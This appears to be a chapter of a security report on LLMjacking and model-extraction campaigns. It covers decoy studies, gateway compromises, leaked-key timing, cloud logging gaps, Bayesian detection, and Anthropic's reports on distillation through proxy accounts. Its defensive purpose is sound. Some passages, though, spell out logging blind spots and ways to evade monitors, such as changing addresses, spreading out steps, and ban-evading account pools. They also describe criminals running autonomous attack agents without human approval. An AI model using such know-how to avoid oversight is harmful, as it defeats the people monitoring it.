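*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business built on such servers. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. In their account, bots first search the internet for open models. Two to eight hours after a public scan, machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc test the servers with placeholder keys such as "sk-test-1234", list their models and assess how good the answers are. The marketplace then offers access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

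Not all of the 35,000 attack sessions reported in news of the operation were part of it. In the longer version of their report, Cohen and Fogel explain that a decoy recorded the sessions over 40 days and that they came from several groups. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and the operation. They also give an average of 972 attacks a day, although 35,000 sessions over 40 days would average 875.

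In 2026 intruders also began using hijacked models to run AI agents. Between February and June, Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, recorded tens of thousands of simple checks on its decoys, most of them to find out whether a server was working and which models it had. In March, it saw one visitor list a decoy's models and then send it a set of hacking tools for an agent to use. Another visitor connected OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent, to a decoy that accepted a default key.

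*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec captured a more ambitious agent that summer. Its operators mistook a decoy for a working model and sent it their complete instructions, along with about 74 tool definitions. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, searching for new targets, breaking into them and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a hidden script that installed such software. The decoy ran neither the agent nor the script, so these records show what the operators intended but not whether the agent could have done it.

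An agent's traffic looks different from a reseller's. It may come from one address, with long prompts, many tool definitions and a steady series of requests. But legitimate programming agents send similar traffic, so a provider would have to examine what the tools do as well as how many there are.

### Attacks on AI gateways

A gateway is a server that forwards a company's requests to several model providers. It holds the company's keys for all of them, so one break-in can expose many accounts. Microsoft (2026) investigated three compromises of AI servers in August, using telemetry from the affected systems rather than decoys.

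The first victim ran LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. The intruders ran code inside the gateway's process and read its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These contained provider keys and a database password. The intruders used the password to copy the table of keys that the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed mining software, removed other criminals' miners and added a login key so they could return.

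The second server ran RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions from a company's documents. The intruders altered the application so that it sent them a copy of every provider key entered from then on. Replacing the stolen keys would not have helped while the altered code remained, because the intruders would have received the new ones too. Several days earlier, the intruders had made the server contact an unfamiliar outside address, which Microsoft considers a useful early warning.

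The third ran Kestra, which automates tasks. The intruders created a task that opened a command shell, searched other containers for passwords and keys, and started a miner. A gateway that opens a shell is suspicious, but Kestra normally runs commands, so the same rule would not work for both.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes similar behaviour on decoys. Attackers tried the LiteLLM gateway's default key, "sk-1234", and asked the model for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider's key or use the model themselves. Some read the gateway's master key from the running program because it was not stored in a file. On another decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named after the settings folder of Claude Code, a programming agent.

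The three cases show what intruders did on working systems with real keys to steal, which most decoys cannot show. Three cases are too few to show how common such break-ins are, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products that detect them.

### How quickly thieves use a leaked key

In another kind of experiment, researchers leak keys on purpose and time their first use. Cabra describes in *LLMjacking in the Wild* how the security company Entro placed working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The keys' strict permissions let thieves look around the account but not run a model. Thieves first tried the keys an average of 17 minutes after publication, and the fastest attempt came after nine minutes. Entro used only a few AWS accounts, so the average is rough.

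One thief first asked how much the account was spending. Another, using a web browser, made nine requests to find out which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed. Cabra notes that nobody used GetCallerIdentity, a request defenders often watch for that returns the identity behind a key.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, used canary tokens, which are decoy secrets that alert their owner when someone tries to use them. The decoy web servers gave each thief newly created AWS keys, which made it possible to match each use to a particular theft. Over six days, a group of Google Cloud machines took about 52 sets of keys. They disguised their requests as those of web crawlers from companies such as OpenAI and xAI while looking for files in which programmers keep model keys.

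On 29 August one of these machines tried to use Amazon's cheapest Nova model ten seconds after taking the keys. AWS refused all 19 of its attempts. A machine on another continent did the same on 3 September, also after ten seconds. In a separate attack, other machines made 34 requests in one second to check whether stolen keys could send emails and text messages. These machines did call GetCallerIdentity, which is absent from Entro's records, so attackers do not always skip it.

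Entro measured its 17 minutes from when it published a key, so the figure includes the time thieves needed to find it. hrbrmstr measured the ten seconds from when the thief received the key. In a similar case on longform.social, the delay was 28 to 48 seconds. One machine took the keys and another used them, so blocking the first machine's address would not have stopped the second.

These delays leave little time for a person to respond, and changing keys every night would be much too slow. But thieves who collect keys to sell may wait longer, and an experiment that ends after a few days would miss them.

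Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, applied the method to the model providers themselves. Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing decoy secrets. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each secret appeared in only one prompt to one provider, so any attempt to use it showed where it had leaked. The team found breaches at three providers. This method can reveal a breach without access to the provider's logs, but only if the intruder tries to use a stolen secret.

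### What the numbers count

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that Shodan listed within three hours and that strangers began probing an hour later. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports on an Ollama decoy that recorded two campaigns. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, published at the SANS Internet Storm Center, Stevens (2026) describes repeatedly finding the title question in decoy logs. Stevens thinks the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to attack.

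| Source | Sensor | Period | Sample and unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | Logs of stolen AWS keys | Several months in 2024 | 85,000 requests |
| Cohen and Fogel | One decoy | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Enterprise Security Tech | Ollama decoy | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,000 sessions |
| Zenity Labs | Decoys of four products | February to June 2026 | Tens of thousands of requests, hundreds of addresses |
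| Elzer and colleagues | Four Ollama decoys | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests, 2,793 addresses |
| Markovic, on Symantec | One decoy | Includes summer 2026 | 127,000 requests, tens of thousands of addresses |
| Lenhard | 14 decoys | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests, 11,312 addresses |
| Kaspersky | One decoy | One month | 113,000 requests, 23% aimed at AI |
| Wiz | Decoys of at least six products | 90 days | No totals |
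| Microsoft | Telemetry from real servers | Published August 2026 | Three compromises |
| Cabra | Working AWS keys | No dates | Hundreds of attempts to run models |
| hrbrmstr | Decoy web servers and AWS keys | Six days, August to September 2026 | About 52 sets of stolen keys |
| Moore | Secrets in two million prompts | July to November 2026 | Three breached providers |

A session can contain many requests, and one person can use many addresses, so these totals cannot be added together or used to show a trend. The choice of unit also affects comparisons within a single study. Elzer and colleagues' two simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and their two more elaborate ones received 87,584, but each pair attracted about 1,800 addresses. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one of the simpler decoys, more than a fifth of all requests in the study.

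The share of visitors who try to use a model is also uncertain. About 6% of addresses in Lenhard's data asked for any output, while about 36% of those in the Danish study called Ollama's main function for generating text. Lenhard's decoys also attracted people looking for website passwords and flaws in unrelated software, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of these observers sell security products, so reporting many attacks helps their marketing, and they choose which incidents to publish. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* openly links the company's research on decoys to the detection products it builds. The Danish study is a useful check because it comes from a university. In it, 79% of requests were only for information about the server and its models. Lenhard, whose company sells fraud detection, put the share of such requests at 76.5%. The similar figures support the companies'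 general description of attackers' behaviour, but not their estimates of the damage.

### Which behaviours could be innocent

Several behaviours recur across these sources. Most of them also have a harmless explanation.

| Behaviour | Recorded by | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing models or checking the server's version | Elzer and colleagues, Lenhard, Cabra | Ordinary software connecting to the service, or a research scanner |
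| Asking a trivial question or the model's name | Elzer and colleagues, Stevens, Wiz | A developer or monitoring program testing the connection |
| Sending a malformed request | Sysdig | A programming mistake |
| Checking the account's spending | Cabra | A budgeting tool |
| Enabling a new model | Sysdig | The start of a new project |
| Checking or deleting prompt logging | Sysdig | A security audit, or a company's privacy policy |
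| Trying default or placeholder keys | Cohen and Fogel, Wiz | A developer who forgot to change a test setting |
| Using a key seconds after its creation | hrbrmstr | Software that sets up new servers automatically |
| Reading stored keys from inside a gateway | Microsoft | An administrator fixing a fault |

One of Lenhard's visitors sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times and asked for a reply that began with "ROUTER_OK". This looks like an automatic check by a program that distributes requests among several servers. A reseller of stolen access needs such a program, but so does any company that uses more than one model provider.

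The order and timing of several behaviours reveal more than any one of them. A developer might check spending, enable a model and turn off logging over a month. It would be much more suspicious if someone used a key that had only ever been used to store files to do all three within a minute, from a new address, and then send thousands of prompts. Some details are also hard to explain innocently, such as a request labelled as xAI's crawler that comes from a rented Google server.

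Before using such combinations to trigger alarms, a provider would have to count how often they occur in the logs of known customers.

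## Working systems: what happens from login to alarm

A provider that has counted how often each behaviour occurs with stolen keys and with keys in legitimate use can use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a thief is using a particular key. The example in this section uses invented rates, but a real detector could do the same calculation. It follows one key for Amazon's Bedrock. The key's owner runs a program that summarises customer complaints and sends about 200 requests a day from one server to one model. At 14:10 one day, a thief starts using the key from a rented machine.

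As in the theory section, thieves are using 100 of 1,000,000 keys, so the odds that any one key is in a thief's hands are about 1 to 10,000. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets a detector add up evidence instead of multiplying it. In base 10, every key starts with a score of −4, and a score of 0 means that theft and honest use are equally likely. Each signal then adds:

points = log₁₀(share of stolen keys that show the signal / share of honest keys that show it)

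A signal that is ten times as common with stolen keys adds 1 point.

### What the service records

The thief's first request leaves an entry in CloudTrail, which records ordinary model calls by default (AWS, *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*). The separate log of prompts and answers is off by default (AWS, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*). Calls to Bedrock's agents count as "data events", which the customer must also switch on and pay for.

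Bedrock has a second address for requests, called bedrock-mantle, which works with software written for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own services. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* states that even ordinary model calls to this address are data events. CloudTrail therefore doesn't record a thief's model calls there unless the owner has enabled data event logging. The prompt log doesn't cover this address either, and detection rules that search the records for the older service name will miss these calls.

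Google and Microsoft record less about individual model calls by default.

| Service | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the customer switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, main address | Ordinary model calls, with key, sender's address, client software and model | Prompts and answers; calls to agents |
| Bedrock, second address | Administrative actions, such as listing models | Model calls |
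| Google Cloud | Administrative changes | Model calls, with caller and address; prompts and answers, in a separate log |
| Microsoft Azure | Total requests and tokens for each model; administrative actions | Individual requests; prompts and answers, through a separate gateway |

According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information*, customers cannot turn off the log of administrative changes, but they have to turn on the log of model calls themselves. The comparison in Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* shows that no single log holds both a prompt and the identity of the person who sent it, so an investigator who finds an abusive prompt has to match it with an entry in another log to identify the sender.

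Azure OpenAI does not store resource logs, which include individual requests, until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Even then, the logs leave out prompts and answers, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration* by Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs.

Records can also arrive late. Microsoft tells Azure customers to allow up to 15 minutes for log data and about five hours for cost data. At Sysdig's worst-case rate of $46,080 a day for stolen Bedrock access, a five-hour delay would cost $9,600. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026) still recommends sending billing alarms to the security team, because some organisations notice the bill before they notice the intruder.

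A customer can also pay the cloud company to watch for misuse. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, has an option called AI Protection that collects model calls through its own channel. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, the customer doesn't have to set up logging and cannot change what the channel records. An intruder with the owner's permissions should therefore be unable to limit those records. GuardDuty's basic plan can already flag someone who switches off the prompt log.

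There is little evidence on how many companies collect such records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Report* found that 82% of organisations could not see in real time what their AI systems were doing, based on a 2026 survey of more than 900 security leaders. Miggo Security, which sells products for this purpose, commissioned the survey. A company can keep complete logs without watching them in real time, so the 82% may include companies that keep logs.

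### Linking requests to one actor

The detector next must identify which requests come from the same person or group. It first splits the key's traffic by address and client software. This separates the owner's server from the thief's machine, so the detector can score the thief's requests without mixing in the owner's.

The detection system then looks for other keys and accounts that share an address, a device or a payment card with the new stream. A rare item makes a stronger link than a common one, and a simple way to weight links is log₁₀(N / n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that share the item. Among 1,000,000 accounts, a payment card used by two of them has a weight of 5.7, while an address that 10,000 customers share through a mobile network has a weight of 2. Following weak links from account to account is risky, because one shared office address could put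 an honest customer in a thief's group.

In the example, the rented machine has also used two other customers' keys within the past hour. Suppose this happens with 20% of stolen keys and 1% of keys in legitimate use, since a consultant may manage several clients' accounts from one office. The signal adds 1.3 points and raises the score to −2.7, which still corresponds to only a 0.2% probability of theft. Only the provider can see this link, because each customer sees only their own records.

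Some keys make linking harder. According to Google Cloud, when several people share a standard key, the audit log records their addresses but attributes every request to the same service account. Customers cannot read an audit log of model calls made with keys for Google's simplified "express mode". Bedrock's prompt log lets callers label their requests, for example with a team name, but a thief could copy the label. Bedrock fills in every other field, according to AWS.

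In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell the actions of AI agents from those of people. These organisations would find it hard to keep separate baselines for an employee and an agent that uses the employee's login.

### Choosing what to measure

A feature is a quantity that the detector calculates from the records and compares with a baseline. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, GuardDuty's features include the type of call, the model, the sender's address and network operator, and the client software. GuardDuty also tracks the average number of tokens in prompts and answers. It keeps baselines for each identity and for the whole account, so it can recognise behaviour that is new for one employee but normal for the company.

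Request counts depend on how the service writes its records. When a program asks Bedrock to send an answer piece by piece, CloudTrail writes one entry for the call and another when the answer is complete. AWS warns that counting both overstates the volume. If the owner of the example key switched to piece-by-piece answers, a count of both entries would rise from 200 to 400 a day with no extra requests. With a standard deviation of 40, the key would score 5 on the usual scale and set off a false alarm.

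For the hour of day, it is safer to count nights than requests. The key may have made 6,000 requests in 30 days, none of them at night, but one program sent them all, so treating each request as separate evidence can make the baseline look more reliable than it is. After 30 quiet nights, a common estimate of the chance of activity on the next one is (0 + 1) / (30 + 2), or about 3%. The thief in the example uses the key in the afternoon, so the hour adds nothing to the score.

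Errors can reveal someone testing what a key can do, if the log records them correctly. Sysdig's *Bedrock Slip* reports that after 8 July 2024 some failed Bedrock calls appeared in CloudTrail as successes. A rule that looked for validation errors, like the one described in the first section, would have missed these calls.

Prompt similarity is probably the best feature for a key with one narrow job. A detector can turn each prompt into an embedding and compare it with those of the key's earlier prompts. Complaints that share a template would be very similar to each other, but a thief's role-play prompts would not resemble them. This comparison requires the prompt log, which is off in the example.

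For agents, the detector can count requests to use software tools. One of Elastic's rules, reproduced in the rule catalogue detection.fyi, looks for unusually many tool requests in a single Bedrock answer compared with the caller's own history. The rule counts the requests in the model's output, which may differ from the actions the agent carried out.

### Adding up the evidence

The table shows how the score changes over the first ten minutes. Each percentage includes only keys that show the signals in the rows above it.

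| Time | Signal | Stolen keys | Honest keys | Points | Score | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | None yet | – | – | – | −4.0 | 0.01% |
| 14:10 | Address also used with other customers' keys | 20% | 1% | 1.3 | −2.7 | 0.2% |
| 14:10 | Address new for this key | 100% | 10% | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2% |
| 14:10 | Client software new for this key | 75% | 30% | 0.4 | −1.3 | 5% |
| 14:11 | Check on whether the prompt log is on | 30% | 3% | 1.0 | −0.3 | 33% |
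| 14:12 | Calls to three new models | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 14:20 | 400 requests in ten minutes | 60% | 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 96% |

New client software adds only 0.4 points because it often appears together with a new address for a harmless reason, such as a move to a new server. Suppose that on a normal day 2% of legitimate keys show a new address and 3% show new software. If the two were unrelated, both would appear on 0.06% of legitimate keys. If both actually appear on 0.6%, the signals are correlated, and adding their separate points would exaggerate the evidence tenfold.

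Treating overlapping signals as independent would mostly harm honest customers. Suppose an owner moves a program to a new server, updates its software and tries a new model on the same day, and that a new model, like a new address, appears on 2% of honest keys regardless of the other signals. If the three signals are treated as independent, they add 1.7, 1.4 and 1.6 points, bringing the score to 0.7 and the probability of theft to 83%. Accounting for the overlap reduces the last two values to 0.4 and 0.6 points, and the probability to about 5%.

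Signals are safest to add together when they have different harmless causes. A shared payment card, a check on the prompt log and a change in the subject of the prompts rarely have the same innocent explanation. The number of requests, the number of tokens and the bill measure nearly the same thing, so only one should count in full. The hour and the country also overlap, because both can change when an employee travels.

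Similarly, GuardDuty's alarm for unusual token volumes goes off only if other unusual signals accompany the high volume, according to AWS. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes separate alarms for unusual access and unusual volume, and says that valid requests may trigger the access alarm if they differ greatly from earlier use.

### Baselines for new and changing accounts

A new account has no history to compare its activity with, so some alarms stay silent at first. The security company Palo Alto Networks has an alarm for sudden spikes in model requests. Its documentation, *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*, lists an activation period of 14 days and a training period of 30 days, so a new customer would presumably get no protection from this alarm for at least two weeks. Microsoft's alarm for unusual exposure of sensitive data also stays silent for a while on new resources.

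A detector can fill the gap with data from similar accounts and give the account's own history more weight as it grows:

baseline = (n × own average + m × peer average) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of days of history, and m determines how long the peer average influences the baseline. With m set to 10, a new account that averages 200 requests a day, when similar accounts average 50, has a baseline of 100 after five days and about 163 after thirty. The provider should also compare the account with its peers separately, to catch accounts that were fraudulent from the start.

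Older accounts need a baseline that follows changes in use. A common method moves it a small part of the way towards each day's count:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × today's count

Suppose the owner launches a product and use rises from 200 to 900 requests a day. If the standard deviation stays at 40, the usual threshold of three standard deviations would set off an alarm every day for about five weeks. Faster updating would shorten this period, but it would also help a thief who increases use slowly. Even when the baseline updates at 5% a day, a thief who raises use by two requests each day stays only about 40 requests, or one standard deviation, above it. After 100 days the thief is making 200 extra requests a day. A frozen copy of the original baseline, which Khilar also recommends, would give that day a score of about 5.

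The owner can resolve the conflict by confirming that the growth is legitimate. The provider can then reset both baselines. Until then, the provider should keep days with unresolved alarms out of the moving baseline.

### Ranking the alarms

Staff can examine only some of the alarms, so they have to choose which to examine first. One option is to rank them by the probability of theft multiplied by the likely loss. A 96% chance of a theft that costs $2,000 an hour is an expected loss of $1,920 an hour. A 5% chance that someone is copying weights worth $10 million is an expected loss of $500,000, so an analyst should look at that case first even though it is probably harmless.

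Commercial systems rank general anomalies fairly low. AWS rates both of its model-use anomalies as low severity by default, and Palo Alto Networks rates its spike alarm as low or medium. Microsoft rates unusual access as medium, but rates access through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, as high. Elastic gives 47 points out of 100 to rapid requests to a single model and 73 to its rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*. The logging rule needs no baseline, but an administrator's planned changes also trigger it.

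Alarms often carry a label from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The thief's first calls fit *AI Model Inference API Access*, which covers attackers who reach a model through its normal interface. That definition includes legitimate access, so the label does not mean that anyone broke the law. If the thief were copying the model, the label would be *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*.

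AWS labels high token volumes "Cost Harvesting", which it describes as an attempt to inflate the victim's costs. A thief who resells access causes the same costs but wants the model's answers, so the label describes the activity without establishing the motive.

A language model can help by combining related alarms into one case. Nuth, of the security company Tenable, illustrates this with an attack from November 2025. The case opens with medium confidence when someone uses stolen credentials from an unfamiliar address. Confidence rises when the intruder checks the prompt log. The system then adds the model calls and a new program that creates more credentials to the case. An analyst would open one case instead of more than 30 alarms.

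Elastic offers similar triage. This method first drew attention to the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Elastic demonstrated its system on a replay with mock data, and Nuth's example is also an illustration, so neither provides an error rate. The reviewing model may also read text that the intruder wrote to mislead it. A person should be able to see the original records behind the model's summary.

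### Throttling, blocking and revoking

The right response depends on the harm it would do if the alarm were false. Suppose staff need six hours to reach the key's owner, during which a theft would cost $12,000. That is close to Sysdig's worst-case rate. Limiting the new address to a few requests an hour, or blocking it, hurts the owner only if the owner is the one using it. Either is worth doing, compared with doing nothing, if

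p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability of theft, L is the loss prevented and C is the cost to an honest owner. If throttling would cost an honest owner $400, it makes sense above a probability of about 3%. If blocking the address would cost $4,000, it makes sense above 25%.

Revoking the key stops the owner's program even when the theft is real. If this costs $9,000, revocation makes sense only when p × $12,000 exceeds $9,000, so the probability p must be above 75%. Revocation is still the safer choice for a confirmed theft, because the thief can evade a block by switching machines.

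A detector that updated the score after every event would throttle the new address at 14:10 and block it at 14:11. One that checked all the evidence every ten minutes would act at 14:20, after the thief had made 400 requests. Palo Alto Networks lists a test period of ten minutes for its alarm.

False alarms can do customers more harm than delaying a few requests. Amazon also checks Bedrock traffic for violations of its terms and may email the customer to ask about their use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. An honest company could therefore lose its service because nobody reads the email address it used to open the account. A second channel for urgent messages and a quick way to appeal would reduce that risk.

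Before changing anything, investigators should copy the relevant logs to an account the intruder cannot reach and note which permissions and other credentials have been created with the key. In a rule reproduced in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, Elastic advises applying quotas and tighter permissions during the investigation, turning on the prompt log if it is off, and replacing or disabling the credentials once abuse is confirmed. Watching for longer can show what the thief wants, but the owner pays for the thief's continued use, and the prompt log also records the owner's prompts.

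Much of this work is the customer's responsibility. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes Amazon responsible for incidents in the service itself and customers responsible for incidents on their own side, which would normally include an employee leaking a key.

### Alarms for training platforms

An intruder with a machine learning engineer's credentials may never query the model, so the detector has to look for sequences of administrative and file operations instead.

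Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* provides such searches for SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training models. One finds any identity and address that listed the models, requested a model's details, checked the storage area's version settings and downloaded a file, all within 24 hours. A search for tampering also looks for an upload, because an intruder may replace the original model with an altered one. Another search covers notebooks, the online workspaces where engineers write and run code. It finds anyone who changes a notebook's startup script, then stops and restarts the notebook so that the script runs.

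The searches found the simulated attacks, but Hawkins gives no false positive rate. Engineers' normal work could also match the searches, so a company would need to compare each match with the engineer's history. An intruder could avoid a match by changing address between steps or spreading the steps over two days.

The search for model theft needs a record of downloads, but AWS classes reading a stored file as a data event, which CloudTrail does not log by default. A company that runs the search without enabling these events could find no downloads and conclude that nobody took a model, even if someone did.

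For Microsoft's training platform, Hawkins combines storage records with records of who opened models. For MLflow, a program that tracks training runs, administrators must start the server with extra logging options. Hawkins then searches the server's log for model downloads and for the name of MLOKit, IBM's own attack tool. An attacker can remove this signature by changing the tool's code. Hawkins and Thompson also recommend alarms for unauthorised access to training data and for vulnerabilities in the training software.

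Elastic advises companies to watch for outcomes instead of trusting or blocking particular tools. It names four: a data-processing program opens a command shell or downloads code, someone collects credentials, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, and a new program contacts an unfamiliar destination. Cloud logs are better for showing the unusual use of credentials, while server records can show the other three. Elastic also has rules that detect when someone first uses a long-lived key from a given address and when someone uses a token from several addresses.

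Elastic recommends keeping these alarms on even for approved coding agents, because an intruder may be controlling the agent. Companies can instead reduce false alarms from routine actions, such as repeated software installations on a build machine.

### The privacy cost of reading prompts

MITRE ATLAS recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI models and the intermediate steps of agents. According to its guidance, as reproduced by Prompt Risk DB, logging can also discourage intruders who want to stay hidden. But prompts may contain medical records, unpublished code or legal advice, which intruders could steal from the logs.

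AWS's retention rules on Bedrock vary by model. AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags it. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read flagged conversations. It does not share the stored text with the models' developers.

Customers can ask for their prompts not to be stored, but this may limit which models they can use. AWS's *Data retention* explains that setting "store=false" does not guarantee deletion, because some models may still keep data for safety review. A customer who needs a guarantee must set the retention mode to "none", and then cannot use models whose makers require human review as a condition of access. For the two Claude models, eligible companies can avoid retention until the end of 2026. After that, Amazon plans to let them hold the encryption keys and choose the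 storage.

A provider can also keep less information. According to Google Cloud, its customers can choose to log only a fraction of requests and answers. At a rate of 10%, the log would contain about 40 of the thief's 400 requests, which is enough to show what the thief was doing, but a single revealing prompt would have a 90% chance of not being logged. The provider could instead calculate the length, subject and similarity of each prompt as it arrives and then delete the text. The detector would keep most of its features, but an investigator would have no prompt to read if the owner disputed the alarm.

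## Case reports: tracing coordinated copying campaigns

Most public evidence of model extraction outside the laboratory comes from providers accusing competitors. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so none of the three could have signed up openly.

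| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it targeted | Main evidence for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
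| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax sent almost four fifths of the traffic. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, sent about 1%.

### Prompts that looked harmless one at a time

Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt from the campaigns. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Many businesses could have written it. Anthropic saw a pattern only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times. If 400 accounts had sent 20,000 of these prompts, the average would have been only 50 per account.

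The accounts were also lightly used on average. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Anthropic does not give the period, but over three months that would be about seven a day. Use varied widely between campaigns. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

Four signals became visible when Anthropic compared accounts with each other:

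- **Timing.** DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic took this for load balancing, in which a program spreads requests over several accounts to get more answers and to keep going if it loses one. Khilar's timing experiments looked for the same kind of program.
- **Payment.** Accounts with no declared connection shared payment methods.
- **Structure.** The prompts repeated the same wording and layout with small changes.
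- **Focus.** Huge volumes concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training a model.

Honest customers can produce each of these signals. A company may buy fifty subscriptions with one card, and an app may put every user's question into the same template. Prompts used for copying can also have honest uses. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes methods such as asking a model to write out its reasoning, criticise someone else's reasoning, or explain how it grades an answer. A maths tutor, an editor or a researcher might make the same requests. The Forum says these harmless uses make detection a significant technical challenge.

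The combination is harder to explain innocently, because a business with fifty subscriptions has no obvious reason to register them under fifty unrelated names and run them from one program. But Anthropic has not published how many harmless groups of accounts show the same combination, so outsiders cannot calculate how strong this evidence is.

### The trade in proxy accounts

The companies reached Claude largely through commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. Anthropic calls the services' networks of accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. The services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

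According to Lawfare, a supply chain supports these services. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, others provide foreign phone numbers for text-message checks, and others let Chinese customers use local payment methods. When a forged identity document doesn't work, agents travel to poor countries and recruit real people to complete the identity check. The proxies, known as "transfer stations", sit between the customers and the American provider.

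Many customers of access resellers just want to use the models. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column, retells an American report about a Beijing office building where six of about thirty tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. The headline price is a tenth of the official one. A reseller charging that little could hardly pay the normal rate for every request. This fits Anthropic's later claim that proxies use stolen cards and keys, but shared subscriptions could also explain the discount.

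Mixed traffic dilutes the hostile queries within each account, which raises the number of queries needed for detection (see the theory section). A mixed account also has more than one user, so an investigator who traces some of its requests to DeepSeek cannot assume that DeepSeek sent the rest.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a better idea of how heavily individual accounts were used. It describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime, and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). For four of them, dividing the published totals gives a rough daily rate.

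| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Busiest day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days in June | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

Zhipu's rate is based on the assumption that both figures cover the same ten days. The steady key from the first section set off an alarm at 320 requests a day. A similar limit would probably have caught many of Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day, but hardly any of Moonshot's, because someone who sends six requests a day looks like an occasional user.

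Anthropic tries to connect proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. A ban can also reveal connections between groups of accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If the same kind of prompt disappears from one group of accounts and reappears in another within hours, the two groups probably have the same user. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the investigators had to attribute individual requests as well as accounts.

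### Copying with other people's questions

According to Anthropic, several companies in 2026 acted much like resellers that keep the answers to their customers' questions. Khilar did not simulate such resellers.

Moonshot forwarded some requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed the users Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, but later sent their conversations to Claude to produce training data. Real users wrote these prompts, so their content would be of little use for detection. DeepSeek's choice of users also made detection harder, because a provider expects coding tools to send long, frequent requests.

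SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them through apps and routing services. No test of SenseTime's own queries could reveal such a purchase. Anthropic seems to have learned of it because SenseTime also used Claude to write its training software and monitor training runs.

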